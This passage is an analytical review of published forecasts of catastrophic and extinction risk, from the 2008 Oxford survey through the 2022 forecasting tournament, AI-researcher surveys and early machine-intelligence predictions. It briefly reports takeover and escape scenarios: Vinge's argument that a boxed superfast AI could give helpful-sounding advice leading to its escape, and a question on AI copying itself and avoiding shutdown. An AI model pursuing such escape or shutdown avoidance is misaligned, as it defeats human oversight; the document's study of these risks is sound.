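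Rees's British publisher presented his forecast about civilisation as one about the species by subtitling the book *The 50/50 Threat to Humanity's Survival*. Rees recalled, in a talk printed by the New Statesman (2014), that he had called the book *Our Final Century?* but that the British publisher deleted the question mark. The American publisher changed the title to *Our Final Hour*. Tickell (2003), in *A darker future for our pale blue dot*, thought the publishers wanted to frighten readers. He also doubted Rees's odds, because he had more faith in human ingenuity and good sense.

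The estimate rested largely on Rees's fear that new technology might give ordinary citizens the destructive power once held by a few leaders of nuclear states. If a million people had that power, and each had a one-in-a-million chance of using it in a given year, the chance that nobody would use it would be 37% over one year and less than 1% over five. Rees thought repeated smaller attacks might cause society to break down long before an attack on that scale, which helps explain why he predicted a setback rather than extinction.

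Nanotechnology was one of his lesser worries. He considered gray goo a remote possibility, but argued that people should multiply its probability by the number who would die. By this reasoning, a one-in-a-million chance of killing the 6.3 billion people then alive counts as 6,300 deaths. Park put the threat at zero, because bacteria already copy themselves and stop when they run out of food. Zero is too confident, because no bacterium can digest every kind of living matter, and Freitas had calculated what might happen if machines could.

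Rees later told Scientific American that bioterror and bioerror, the subjects of his bet with Pinker, topped his list of risks for the next ten to twenty years. He remained gloomy about the century as a whole. CSER, a Cambridge research centre he co-founded, quotes him as saying people will be lucky to escape "at least some catastrophic setbacks".

### The Oxford survey

In July 2008, researchers and other interested people met in Oxford for a four-day conference on global catastrophic risks. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom 2008) reports an informal survey in which participants gave their best guesses at the chance of various disasters before 2100. The table gives the median answers.

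| Cause of death | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All wars, including civil wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Biggest nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Biggest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
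| All nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% |
| All causes | Not asked | Not asked | 19% |

The estimates for nanotechnology weapons and accidents add up to about a 5.5% chance of extinction, slightly more than for AI. Respondents thought weapons ten times as likely as an accident to cause extinction, which fits the view that Phoenix and Drexler had published in 2004. For AI, the median is the same for a billion deaths as for extinction, so the typical respondent seems to have thought that an AI able to kill a billion people would go on to kill everyone. For nuclear war, the median drops from 10% for a billion deaths to 1% for extinction.

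The medians are not entirely consistent. The median chance of extinction was higher for nanotechnology weapons than for all wars combined, although most people would expect countries to use such weapons in a war. Some respondents may have been thinking of terrorists, or different people may have answered the two questions.

Sandberg and Bostrom advised readers to take the results "with a grain of salt". They did not report how many people took part. They also left out blank answers, though some people may have left a question blank to mean zero, and excluding those people could raise the median a great deal. If 60 out of 100 people answered a question and the other 40 meant zero, the true median would lie between the tenth and eleventh lowest of the 60 answers.

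They also named two biases that might have affected the results. People tend to give a danger a higher total probability when someone splits it into parts, and to overestimate the chance of events that are easy to imagine.

The choice of respondents was another problem, because people who thought these dangers negligible had little reason to spend four days discussing them. Treder and Phoenix gave a talk on molecular manufacturing at the conference, in the same year that Treder postponed their forecast by about five years. Yudkowsky gave two talks. But the programme also included doubters. Tickell gave the opening lecture, and James Hughes spoke on how to avoid the biases of people who expect the world to end.

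Some respondents wanted governments to avoid funding nanotechnology and AI, while others wanted crash programmes so that the right people would get these technologies first.

### What eighteen years can test

Very little of the predicted danger should have appeared by now. The table assumes that each forecaster's hazard rate was constant.

| Forecast | Stated chance | Outcome | Period | Implied chance by the end of 2026 |
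|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leslie, before the doomsday argument | 5% | Extinction | 500 years | 0.3% |
| Leslie, after it | 40% | Extinction | 500 years | 3% |
| Bostrom | At least 25% | Existential catastrophe | No end date | Cannot be calculated |
| Rees | At least 50% | End of present civilisation | To 2100 | At least 15% |
| Sandberg and Bostrom's respondents | 19% | Extinction | Before 2100 | 4% |

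Human survival to 2026 was only 1.04 times as likely if extinction was impossible as it was under the Oxford survey's median estimate. The 5% that respondents gave to nanotechnology weapons implies a chance of about 1% by 2026. Even that is probably too high, because the weapons can't kill anyone before they exist, and a respondent who expected assemblers around 2050 would have put almost none of the risk before 2026.

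The survey's lowest threshold, a million deaths, is more useful because some of its questions can already be scored. Wars have together easily passed it. The Syrian Observatory for Human Rights has counted more than half a million dead in Syria. The UN Development Programme estimated that the war in Yemen had caused 377,000 deaths by the end of 2021, including deaths from hunger and disease. The war in Ethiopia's Tigray region may have killed several hundred thousand more. The median forecast of 98% gets an almost perfect Brier score of 0.0004, though the question was easy for anyone who knew twentieth-century history.

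COVID-19 passed a million confirmed deaths in September 2020. If the virus spread naturally from animals, it was the kind of pandemic to which respondents gave a 60% chance, and that forecast scores 0.16. If it was engineered, it was the kind to which they gave 30%, for a score of 0.49. An unaltered virus that escaped from a laboratory would not clearly fit either category. In any case, the pandemic came early, because a 60% chance by 2100 implies only about an 11% chance by 2020 at a constant rate. Respondents were presumably thinking of new diseases, since AIDS was already killing well over a million people a year at the time of the survey.

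None of the other causes has killed a million people. If rates are constant, the eight medians for a million deaths imply about one such event by the end of 2026. Two have happened, if COVID-19 counts as natural, but that difference is far too small to show that the respondents were too optimistic.

Scoring the survey now also favours pessimists, because a question can be settled before 2100 only if the disaster happens. Someone who had answered 100% to every question would have a perfect score on those settled so far.

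### How nanotechnology fell and AI rose

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord, who had worked at the same Oxford institute as Sandberg and Bostrom, estimated the total risk over the next hundred years at one in six. Nanotechnology no longer had its own entry among his estimates.

| Cause | Oxford survey, 2008: extinction before 2100 | Ord, 2020: existential catastrophe within 100 years |
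|---|---|---|
| AI | 5% | 1 in 10 |
| Nanotechnology | 5% for weapons, 0.5% for accidents | Part of an "other" category with 1 in 50 |
| Engineered pandemic | 2% | 1 in 30 |
| Nuclear war | 1% | 1 in 1,000 |
| Natural pandemic | 0.05% | 1 in 10,000 |
| All causes | 19% | 1 in 6 |

Ord's "other" category also covered oppressive societies that could never be overthrown, microbes from other planets, hostile aliens and extreme scientific experiments. His estimates include more than extinction and run about twenty years longer than the survey's, which should make them higher. The fall in perceived risk from nanotechnology was therefore larger than the table suggests, and the rise for AI was smaller.

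Ord's estimates already allowed for the efforts he expected people to make to reduce the risks. Without those efforts, he would have put the total at about one in three. He also warned that any of his figures could easily be too high or too low by a factor of three, which gives a range for AI of about 3% to 30%.

Nanotechnology has stayed off the main lists since then. Ord's *The Precipice Revisited* (2024) reviewed four of the biggest risks: climate change, nuclear weapons, pandemics and AI. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. A 2024 RAND Corporation assessment for the US government covered AI, pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids, supervolcanoes and climate change.

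Some of this change was a response to evidence. Between 2008 and 2020, AI programs learned to recognise images, beat the best human Go players and write passable prose, while nobody built an assembler. But how much that should have lowered the estimate for nanotechnology depends on when people had expected assemblers.

Suppose a respondent in 2008 gave assemblers a 40% chance of arriving before 2100. If the respondent spread that chance evenly over the years, twelve years without one would lower the chance of arrival to about 37% and the extinction risk from 5.5% to about 5%. If the respondent had put 30 of the 40 percentage points before 2020, the chance of arrival would fall to 14% and the extinction risk to about 2%. The missed dates could justify a large drop in the estimated risk, but only for respondents who had expected assemblers as early as the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology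 did.

Fashion probably explains part of the rest. No experiment in those years showed that assemblers were impossible or would be harmless, but attention moved to other risks. Bostrom, who had once ranked nanotechnology first, published an influential book about superintelligence in 2014. Many of the people making these lists knew each other, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it might seem.

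Forecasters may also now count some of the danger from nanotechnology under AI. In a common scenario, a superintelligent AI kills people with molecular machines it designed. A forecaster has to count those deaths under either nanotechnology or AI, and people who expect AI to come first will naturally choose AI.

In 2002 Bostrom warned of a "good-story bias", which makes scenarios from films and novels seem more likely than dull ones. This bias might have inflated the estimates for gray goo, but it does little to explain the new ranking, because hostile computers make good stories too. The ranking was also not entirely new, since Leslie had considered computers the nearer threat in 1996.

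### Guesses with a percent sign

Leslie and Bostrom gave their personal opinions, and the Oxford respondents gave quick guesses. Hardly any of these numbers came from a model. Once a guess is published, others can use it as if it were a measurement. In 2017 Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie used the survey's 2% for engineered pandemics as one starting point for estimating the value of spending on biosecurity, though they warned that the survey's estimates were probably "highly subjective and unreliable".

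CSER has tried to make the quality of such numbers easier to judge. Its database of published estimates gives the method and evidence behind each one. Researchers assessed how suitable the methods and evidence were and how well each study had used them.

If 7,000 survivors would be enough for humanity to recover, a disease would have to kill more than 99.9999% of today's eight billion people to cause extinction. The deadliest Ebola outbreaks have killed about 90% of the people infected, and even that death rate across the whole world would leave 800 million alive. This does not prove that the survey's 2% estimate is too high, because someone might release several diseases at once or the survivors might face other disasters. The survey does not show whether respondents considered any of this.

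The main defence of such numbers is that vague words are worse. In 1951 American intelligence analysts wrote that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". When one of them, Sherman Kent, asked his colleagues what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%, though they had all agreed to the wording. Ehrlich's claim that extinction "cannot be excluded" is vague in the same way.

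Numbers also make mistakes easier to find. If the Oxford respondents had called nanotechnology weapons and war "serious" dangers instead of giving probabilities, nobody could have noticed the inconsistency that appeared in the medians. And people who fund research have to divide their money, so they act on rough probabilities even if they never write them down.

A more modest defence is that the percentages, even if unreliable, put the dangers in roughly the right order, which is often enough for setting priorities. The history of nanotechnology weakens this defence. In 2008, a funder who divided a budget in proportion to the Oxford medians would have given slightly more to nanotechnology than to AI. By 2020, a funder who followed Ord's table would have given AI at least five times as much as nanotechnology.

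## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 and its first scores

In 2021 the economist Ezra Karger and the psychologist Philip Tetlock looked for existing estimates of the risks to humanity. They found the opinions of individuals such as Ord, and a conference survey whose respondents had answered very quickly. Karger recalls the search in the podcast interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024).

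The two wanted a slower, more careful exercise, so from June to October 2022 their organisation, the Forecasting Research Institute, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. In it, 169 people made forecasts, explained them and tried to change each other's minds. Some of the questions would be settled within a few years, so the institute could eventually score at least some of each participant's forecasts.

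### Two groups and four stages

Eighty-nine of the participants were superforecasters, people with a record of accuracy in earlier tournaments. Those tournaments had mostly covered politics and economics, over periods of up to two years. The other 80 participants were experts on AI, nuclear war, biology, climate or extinction risk in general.

The experts were not a fair sample of their fields. Williams writes in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that the institute recruited them partly through organisations that work on existential risk, and that eight of the 14 biology experts were graduate students. According to FRI, about 42% of the experts had been to a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which gives extinction risk a high priority, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. As at the Oxford conference, people who thought the dangers negligible were probably the most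 likely to stay away.

Participants first made forecasts alone. They then joined teams of only superforecasters or only experts, which the organisers later combined into mixed teams. In the last stage, each team could also read another team's reasoning. Every team wrote a summary of its best arguments for high and low forecasts.

Karger's team spent about six months on definitions. They defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humans within five years. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, it is unclear whether any recorded event would qualify. The Black Death killed perhaps a fifth of humanity, but it took decades. The team defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people being left, which is slightly easier to reach than the death of everyone.

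### Rewards for answers nobody can check

Participants could earn money for accuracy on questions that would resolve by 2030, and for writing persuasive explanations. For later dates, the organisers used reciprocal scoring to reward intersubjective accuracy. Each participant gave their own estimate and guessed those of the other superforecasters and experts, and closer guesses earned a higher score.

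Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) had tested the method in one experiment, reported in *Reciprocal Scoring*. They randomly assigned some people to predict other forecasters' answers and others to predict the events themselves. The two groups were equally accurate, and both were more accurate than a control group. But those predictions could be checked soon afterwards, so the experiment gives little reason to expect the same result for an event in 2100.

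The reward also depends only on the guesses about other people's forecasts. Suppose a participant thinks AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone but expects the median superforecaster to say 0.4%. She earns the most by guessing 0.4% for the others, and she can write 10% as her own view without reducing her reward.

In both groups, the best scorers gave lower estimates of risk than their group as a whole. The top fifth of superforecasters put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.088%, compared with 0.38% for all superforecasters. The top fifth of AI experts, which was only five people, put it at 0.24%, compared with 3% for all AI experts. Hadshar cautions that superforecasters scored higher than experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters; the two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts. Superforecasters are a small community whose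 members often discuss forecasts with each other, so their higher score may partly reflect how well they knew each other.

### What they expected by 2100

The table gives the median estimates. The experts in the first row are all the experts in the tournament, and those in each other row are specialists in that row's subject.

| Cause | Catastrophe: superforecasters | Catastrophe: experts | Extinction: superforecasters | Extinction: experts |
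|---|---|---|---|---|
| All causes | 9% | 20% | 1% | 6% |
| AI | 2.1% | 12% | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear war | 4% | 8% | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 3% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.85% | 0.0018% | 0.01% |

About 30 AI experts and 13 nuclear experts answered. The figures for pathogens come from a separate survey after the tournament, which only seven biology experts completed. The organisers had kept the pathogen questions out of the debates because they feared participants would work out and write down how to cause a pandemic.

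Both groups thought extinction much less likely than did respondents to the 2008 Oxford survey, whose median for all causes was 19%. They also distinguished more sharply between catastrophe and extinction. Dividing the median for extinction by the median for catastrophe shows roughly how likely each group thought a catastrophe was to lead to extinction. For AI, the result is 18% for superforecasters and 25% for experts, compared with 100% in 2008. For nuclear war, it is 2% for superforecasters and 7% for experts.

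The two groups' forecasts differed by only a factor of two for nuclear catastrophe, but by a factor of seven for nuclear extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute suggests that the groups disagreed less about the chance of war than about nuclear winter. Some participants thought that even a war between India and Pakistan could cause a nuclear winter, while others doubted that a global war would.

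The tournament had no separate question on nanotechnology. In their summaries, the teams mentioned tiny machines only as one way an AI might kill people, alongside engineered diseases, nuclear weapons and attacks on supply chains. Sceptics answered that millions of people live in very remote places and that an AI would have little reason to make the great effort needed to hunt them down.

People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for nuclear war and disease. Much of the table may therefore reflect a general sense of how fragile the world is, and the five rows are not separate judgements. Despite their differences, both groups gave AI the largest share when the organisers asked how they would spend an extra $10,000 on reducing these risks.

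### Months of argument

The organisers had hoped that experts would contribute knowledge, superforecasters would contribute judgement, and the two groups would converge. FRI reported that few participants changed their minds, even among the most active, although they could earn money by persuading others.

The clearest shifts Williams reports were in the pathogen estimates, on questions the teams had not been allowed to debate. Between the surveys before and after the tournament, superforecasters cut their estimate of the risk of extinction from engineered pathogens to about a tenth, while the experts' estimate rose slightly, which widened the gap between the groups. Half of the biology experts dropped out between the surveys, so the experts' estimate could have risen without any of them changing their mind.

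Dropout was a problem throughout the tournament, with about half of the experts leaving before the end, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Participants who commented on the results described slow written exchanges with near-strangers. One remembered waiting more than a week for feedback and forgetting the subject in the meantime.

Peter McCluskey, who had questioned Freitas's heat limit in 2000, took part as a superforecaster and was more worried about AI than most of them. In an account that Astral Codex Ten quotes at length, he wrote that persuasion efforts were spread too thinly over 59 questions. He met only a small fraction of the participants, but noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. Many superforecasters saw recent progress as the same kind of hype that had led to earlier disappointments with AI, and pointed to technologies such as the internet that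 had raised economic growth less than enthusiasts predicted. McCluskey thought that after decades of overstating progress, people had begun to understate it, but in 2022 he had little evidence for this that he could put into words.

In May 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, the institute asked a few participants whether they wanted to revise their forecasts, and most did not.

Lack of time does not seem to be the main explanation. In a later project, the Forecasting Research Institute had 22 people who disagreed about AI work only on that subject. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics at 0.12%. Karger estimates that participants spent 50 to 100 hours on the project and largely understood each other's arguments by the end, but their views barely converged.

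They also searched for questions, due to resolve by 2030, whose answers would bring their views closer together. The best question was expected to narrow the gap between them, which had started at about 25 percentage points, by only about one point. One question was whether an independent evaluator would conclude that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. Such a finding would raise the sceptics' estimate from 0.1% to 1%, but they thought it had only about a 1% chance of happening.

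### The questions that had come due by 2025

The tournament had 172 questions, counting a question once for each date it covered. By mid-2025, 38 had known answers, and the institute scored these in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025). Superforecasters and experts did equally well overall. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from chance.

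Both groups were far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public, whose average score would have ranked at about the 3rd percentile of participants. But individual participants could not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The median of many participants' forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, though it did not clearly beat the trend rule either.

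The rules did well partly because many questions asked about rare events that did not happen. For example, superforecasters gave a 1.5% chance that a nuclear weapon would kill more than 1,000 people by 2024, and the nuclear experts gave 2%. No such attack happened, which favours the superforecasters by a likelihood ratio of 1.005 to 1.

Forecasters differed much more on the AI questions. Three of these were about benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. MATH consists of competition problems, MMLU of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and QuALITY of questions about long passages of text. A fourth was about when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

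| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both experts and superforecasters underestimated AI progress, and superforecasters did so by more. Benjamin Todd, who scored a later set of AI forecasts in October 2026, found the same order. Multiplying the four ratios in the table gives a ratio of about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour, but that treats the results as independent, when all four came from the same rapid improvement in language models. If they are counted as a single test, the ratio is nearer 3 to 1.

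The superforecasters were closer than the experts on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology. Since this made them less accurate on climate technology, their lead on AI may partly reflect a tendency to expect a lot from their own subject. The people who gave *Wired* their dates for a molecular assembler seem to have had the same tendency.

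The institute then compared participants' accuracy at predicting events with their estimates of long-term risk, and found that all the correlations were close to zero. This weakens the earlier hint from reciprocal scoring, where the participants who best predicted the crowd's answers gave the lowest estimates of extinction. The finding is weak evidence in either direction, since 38 questions, many related or easy, may be too few to identify the better forecasters.

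### Arrival, and harm after arrival

A benchmark score tests only the part of an AI forecast that concerns the technology's arrival. A survey after the tournament asked participants to suppose that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists by 2070, which gives a rough way to separate disagreement about arrival from disagreement about harm. The survey defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, or AI with an equally large effect on the world.

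| Median chance of extinction | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| From AI, by 2100 | 0.225% | 2% |
| By 2100, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| By 2200, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 7% |

The first row differs from the earlier table because it covers only the people who answered the later survey. In this row, the experts' estimate is about nine times the superforecasters'. If AI can cause extinction by 2100 only when AGI has arrived by 2070, dividing the first row by the second gives each group's implied probability of that arrival, about 23% for superforecasters and 33% for experts. That difference accounts for a factor of 1.5, and the remaining factor of six is disagreement about harm once AGI exists. The calculation is rough, since it divides medians and there were just over twenty experts, but the second factor is much larger than the first.

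Even if the results on MATH and the Olympiad had convinced everyone that AGI would arrive by 2070, the superforecasters' estimate would rise only to about 1% and the experts' to about 6%. Faster progress is a good reason for superforecasters to raise their estimates, perhaps fourfold, but it can't make the two groups agree.

The third row suggests that the groups also disagreed about how long the harm would take. When the forecast period is extended by a century, the superforecasters' estimate triples, while the experts' hardly changes. The 22 people in the later project showed the same pattern. The sceptics and the concerned group gave almost the same chance, 90% and 88%, that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically important work by 2100. The sceptics put the chance of extinction or some other very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years at 30%, compared with 40%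 for the concerned group. Many of the sceptics seem to have expected the danger to come later.

The short-range scores cast doubt on the smallest numbers. Superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI by 2030 at 0.0001%, or one in a million, but they had also given the Olympiad result only a 2.3% chance. If there was a 2% chance that their whole picture of AI was badly wrong, their extinction estimate could be right only if the chance of extinction by 2030 was below one in 20,000 even in that case. Some would accept this, because killing everyone within eight years takes far more than fast progress. But that is a claim about harm, and nothing in the superforecasters' record shows that they can make such fine distinctions. Karger says that researchers do not yet know how to get good forecasts of very unlikely events, and that most evidence on forecasting comes from questions whose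 true probability lies between 20% and 80%.

Waiting for more results will not settle much. As Astral Codex Ten points out, survival to 2100 would hardly distinguish a 3% estimate of extinction risk from a 0.4% one, favouring the lower by about 1.03 to 1. The next large batch of questions comes due in 2030. One of them, again about a technology's arrival, is whether Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. A yes would favour the experts by 9 to 1, and a no would favour the superforecasters by 1.09 to 1.

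### How the wording changes the answer

The tournament had few AI experts, but in late 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. They reported the answers in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). Different respondents saw different versions of the question about extinction, but every version also counted any "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity.

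| What would cause the outcome | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI | 10% | 19.4% |

Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could lead to such an outcome, so the median in the last row should not be higher than the median in the first, but it is twice as large. Naming a mechanism probably made the outcome easier to imagine, a bias that Sandberg and Bostrom had warned about in 2008. The choice between median and mean matters even more. For the same question, the median is 5% and the mean is 16%, because a minority of respondents gave very large probabilities. Writers can therefore quote whichever figure suits how alarming they want to sound.

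The medians are not far from the 3% that the tournament's AI experts gave, especially since disempowerment includes futures in which everyone survives. They are also close to the 5% from Oxford in 2008, although AI changed enormously in between. People may choose 5% partly because it is a convenient round number for something they think is unlikely but worth worrying about.

The institute found that wording had a much larger effect on the public's answers. When it asked people for odds, such as one in a thousand, instead of percentages, their estimates of extinction risk fell by about six orders of magnitude, enough to turn 2% into one in 50 million. Readers of FRI's announcement disagreed about whether the drop came from the odds format or from the very unlikely events that the question gave as examples.

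An employee of the institute thought the tournament's participants would be less affected, because most of the experts already had settled views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. One reader replied that even a smaller effect could matter a great deal, and imagined the superforecasters' answers falling by a factor of a thousand and the experts' by ten thousand. The two groups would then nearly agree, both putting the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at roughly one in 300,000.

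## Early forecasts about machine intelligence, compared with 2026

People have feared the risks estimated in the tournament and the surveys for nearly as long as computers have existed. From the 1960s on, a few mathematicians, roboticists and writers predicted when machines would be at least as intelligent as people and described what might then happen to humanity. Some of the predicted dates have passed, and others are only a few years away.

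### Good's last invention

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British mathematician Irving John Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He thought it "more probable than not" that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the twentieth century.

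Good opened his paper by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He suggested that the machine might be worth a million times as much to the world as the economist John Maynard Keynes, because it would give humanity a good chance of surviving indefinitely. But he added that "the sign is uncertain", meaning that its value could be negative. He thought people might become redundant, and that all would be well only if the machine was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He gave no probability for either outcome.

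Good changed his forecast several times. Luke Muehlhauser (2016) reviewed old AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, a charitable funder, and found that in 1959 Good expected a useful artificial brain in about twenty years. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) guessed that the intelligence explosion would come in 1978, though he admitted that he might be wrong. In 1970 he predicted an ultraintelligent machine around 1994, give or take ten years.

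Good was wrong about the date but surprisingly right about the technology. He expected a very large artificial neural network, a web of simple connected units loosely modelled on the brain. It would do many things in parallel, learn through positive and negative reinforcement, and handle ordinary language well. Today's leading AI models fit this description. He was wrong to suggest that tiny radio transmitters might link the artificial neurons.

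By 1998, Good suspected that the word "survival" in his famous first sentence should be "extinction". He wrote this in a short autobiography for an award ceremony, which Barrat describes in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*. Good thought international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over, and he compared people to lemmings.

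### Vinge's window

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, popularized the word "singularity" for the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) wrote, "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030." He gave specific years because a critic had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such predictions for thirty years, and he did not want his own deadline to keep moving later, as theirs had.

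Vinge thought superhuman intelligence might come from AI, computer networks, close links between people and computers, or biology.

In his 1993 essay "The Coming Technological Singularity", Vernor Vinge called the physical extinction of humanity "one possibility" and gave it no probability. He thought other outcomes might be worse, and offered the way people treat animals as an analogy. He also argued that nobody could prevent the singularity or contain it.

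- Laws against building such a machine would fail, because its economic and military advantages were so large that a ban would only ensure that someone else built it first.
- Locking the machine up would fail. Vinge asked readers to imagine being prisoners whose guards think a million times more slowly than they do. Each minute for the guards would give the prisoner almost two years to think of advice that sounded helpful and led to escape.
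- Rules strict enough to make the machine safe would also make it less capable, so competitors would build the dangerous kind.

Unusually, Vinge also described what people would see if he was wrong. Computer hardware would stop improving in the early 2000s because engineers would be unable to automate the complicated work of designing it. Machines would be very powerful, but none would ever "wake up". Hardware did not level off as he described. In *The Technological Singularity*, his notes for a talk, Vinge (2010) kept the same window and called the singularity the most likely non-catastrophic outcome for the near future. He had also become somewhat more hopeful about people, and argued that machines should want to keep them around as a backup in case of disaster.

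Vinge's window of 2005 to 2030 has four years left. If he had spread a 90% chance evenly across it, he would have given the event a 76% chance of happening by the end of 2026.

### Moravec, Kurzweil and Legg

To forecast when machines would match human intelligence, Hans Moravec estimated how much calculation the brain does, then extended the trend in computer prices to find out when people could buy that much. In an online preface, *Peek at 1998 Moravec book*, he recalls that he first predicted human competence within twenty years, in computers costing millions of dollars. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he changed the forecast to a $10,000 personal computer in forty years, which means 2028. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he expected the hardware to be available in cheap machines in the 2020s.

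Moravec's hardware forecast has come true, if he was right about the brain's computing power. In 1998 he estimated it at about 100 trillion instructions a second, and by 2025 a $2,000 graphics card could do roughly that many arithmetic operations a second. Robots have developed more slowly than he predicted. In *Rise of the Robots* (1999), he wrote that by 2010 robots the size of people, with the mental abilities of a lizard, would vacuum, dust and take out the rubbish. By 2010 shops sold small robot vacuum cleaners, but no machine like the one he described. He forecast a freely moving robot with human intellectual abilities for 2040.

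Moravec predicted in *Mind Children* that "the tide of cultural change" would sweep people aside and that their "artificial progeny" would take their place. He did not regard this as a disaster, and he said it was not oblivion, since he thought of the machines as humanity's children. Someone who wants humans to survive would consider the same future an existential catastrophe.

Ray Kurzweil has long predicted that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029. In this test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. In 2002, Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor $20,000 that his prediction would come true. He is the most hopeful of these forecasters about human survival. Joy reported that Kurzweil gave humanity a better than even chance of surviving, and the publisher of Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) describes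 the book as "fundamentally optimistic".

Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, gave the most complete forecast. In a 2011 interview with the blogger Alexander Kruel, he put the chance of human-level machine intelligence at 10% by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050, provided no global catastrophe stopped progress. He also said the chance of human extinction within about a year of human-level AI might be 5% or 50%, and that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate.

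Legg estimated the arrival of AI and the harm from it separately. Multiplying his numbers gives a 2.5% to 25% chance that AI will have caused human extinction by about 2029. Legg did not make this calculation himself, and the range is wide mostly because of ignorance about the harm.

### Do forecasters expect AI in time to save themselves?

In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) tested a common joke, that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death, and an old complaint, that AI is always about twenty years away. They used 257 predictions that researchers at Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute had gathered from publications since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities. Armstrong reduced each to a single year, taking the middle of any range.

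Of the 55 predictions for which the forecaster's life expectancy could be estimated, only 12 (22%) put AI within five years of the forecaster's expected death. If the dates had been spread evenly over the thirty years before and the thirty years after that death, about 17% would have fallen that close, so the joke that forecasters expect AI around the time they will die has little support.

There is more support for the complaint that AI is always predicted to be about twenty years away. Of 62 predictions by experts, 21 put AI between 16 and 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 by journalists, writers and other non-experts. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. I. J. Good's guesses of 20, 16 and 24 years all fall within that range.

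The experts also often disagreed by fifty years or more, and seven of the 95 predictions were for after 2100. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts had shown no special skill, and that everyone should be much less certain about when AI would arrive. The lack of skill did not surprise them, because people become good at judgements when they quickly learn whether they were right, and few people who predict AI do.

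Muehlhauser warned against reading much into the patterns, because the forecasts came from a small circle. Of the 65 forecasts in a collection begun by contractors for the same institute, 46 came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, futurists who knew each other from 1990s mailing lists, and the people Kruel interviewed. Contractors who knew different people might have found quite different forecasts.

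### When the field was really over-optimistic

Muehlhauser read several histories of AI and many of the original forecasts, and concluded that the greatest excitement about human-level AI lasted only from 1956 to about 1973. His conclusion contrasts with the claim, often made, that AI researchers have promised too much for seventy years.

Some forecasts in those years were too optimistic. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, said that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. In 1967 Marvin Minsky, another founder, wrote that the problem of creating AI would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

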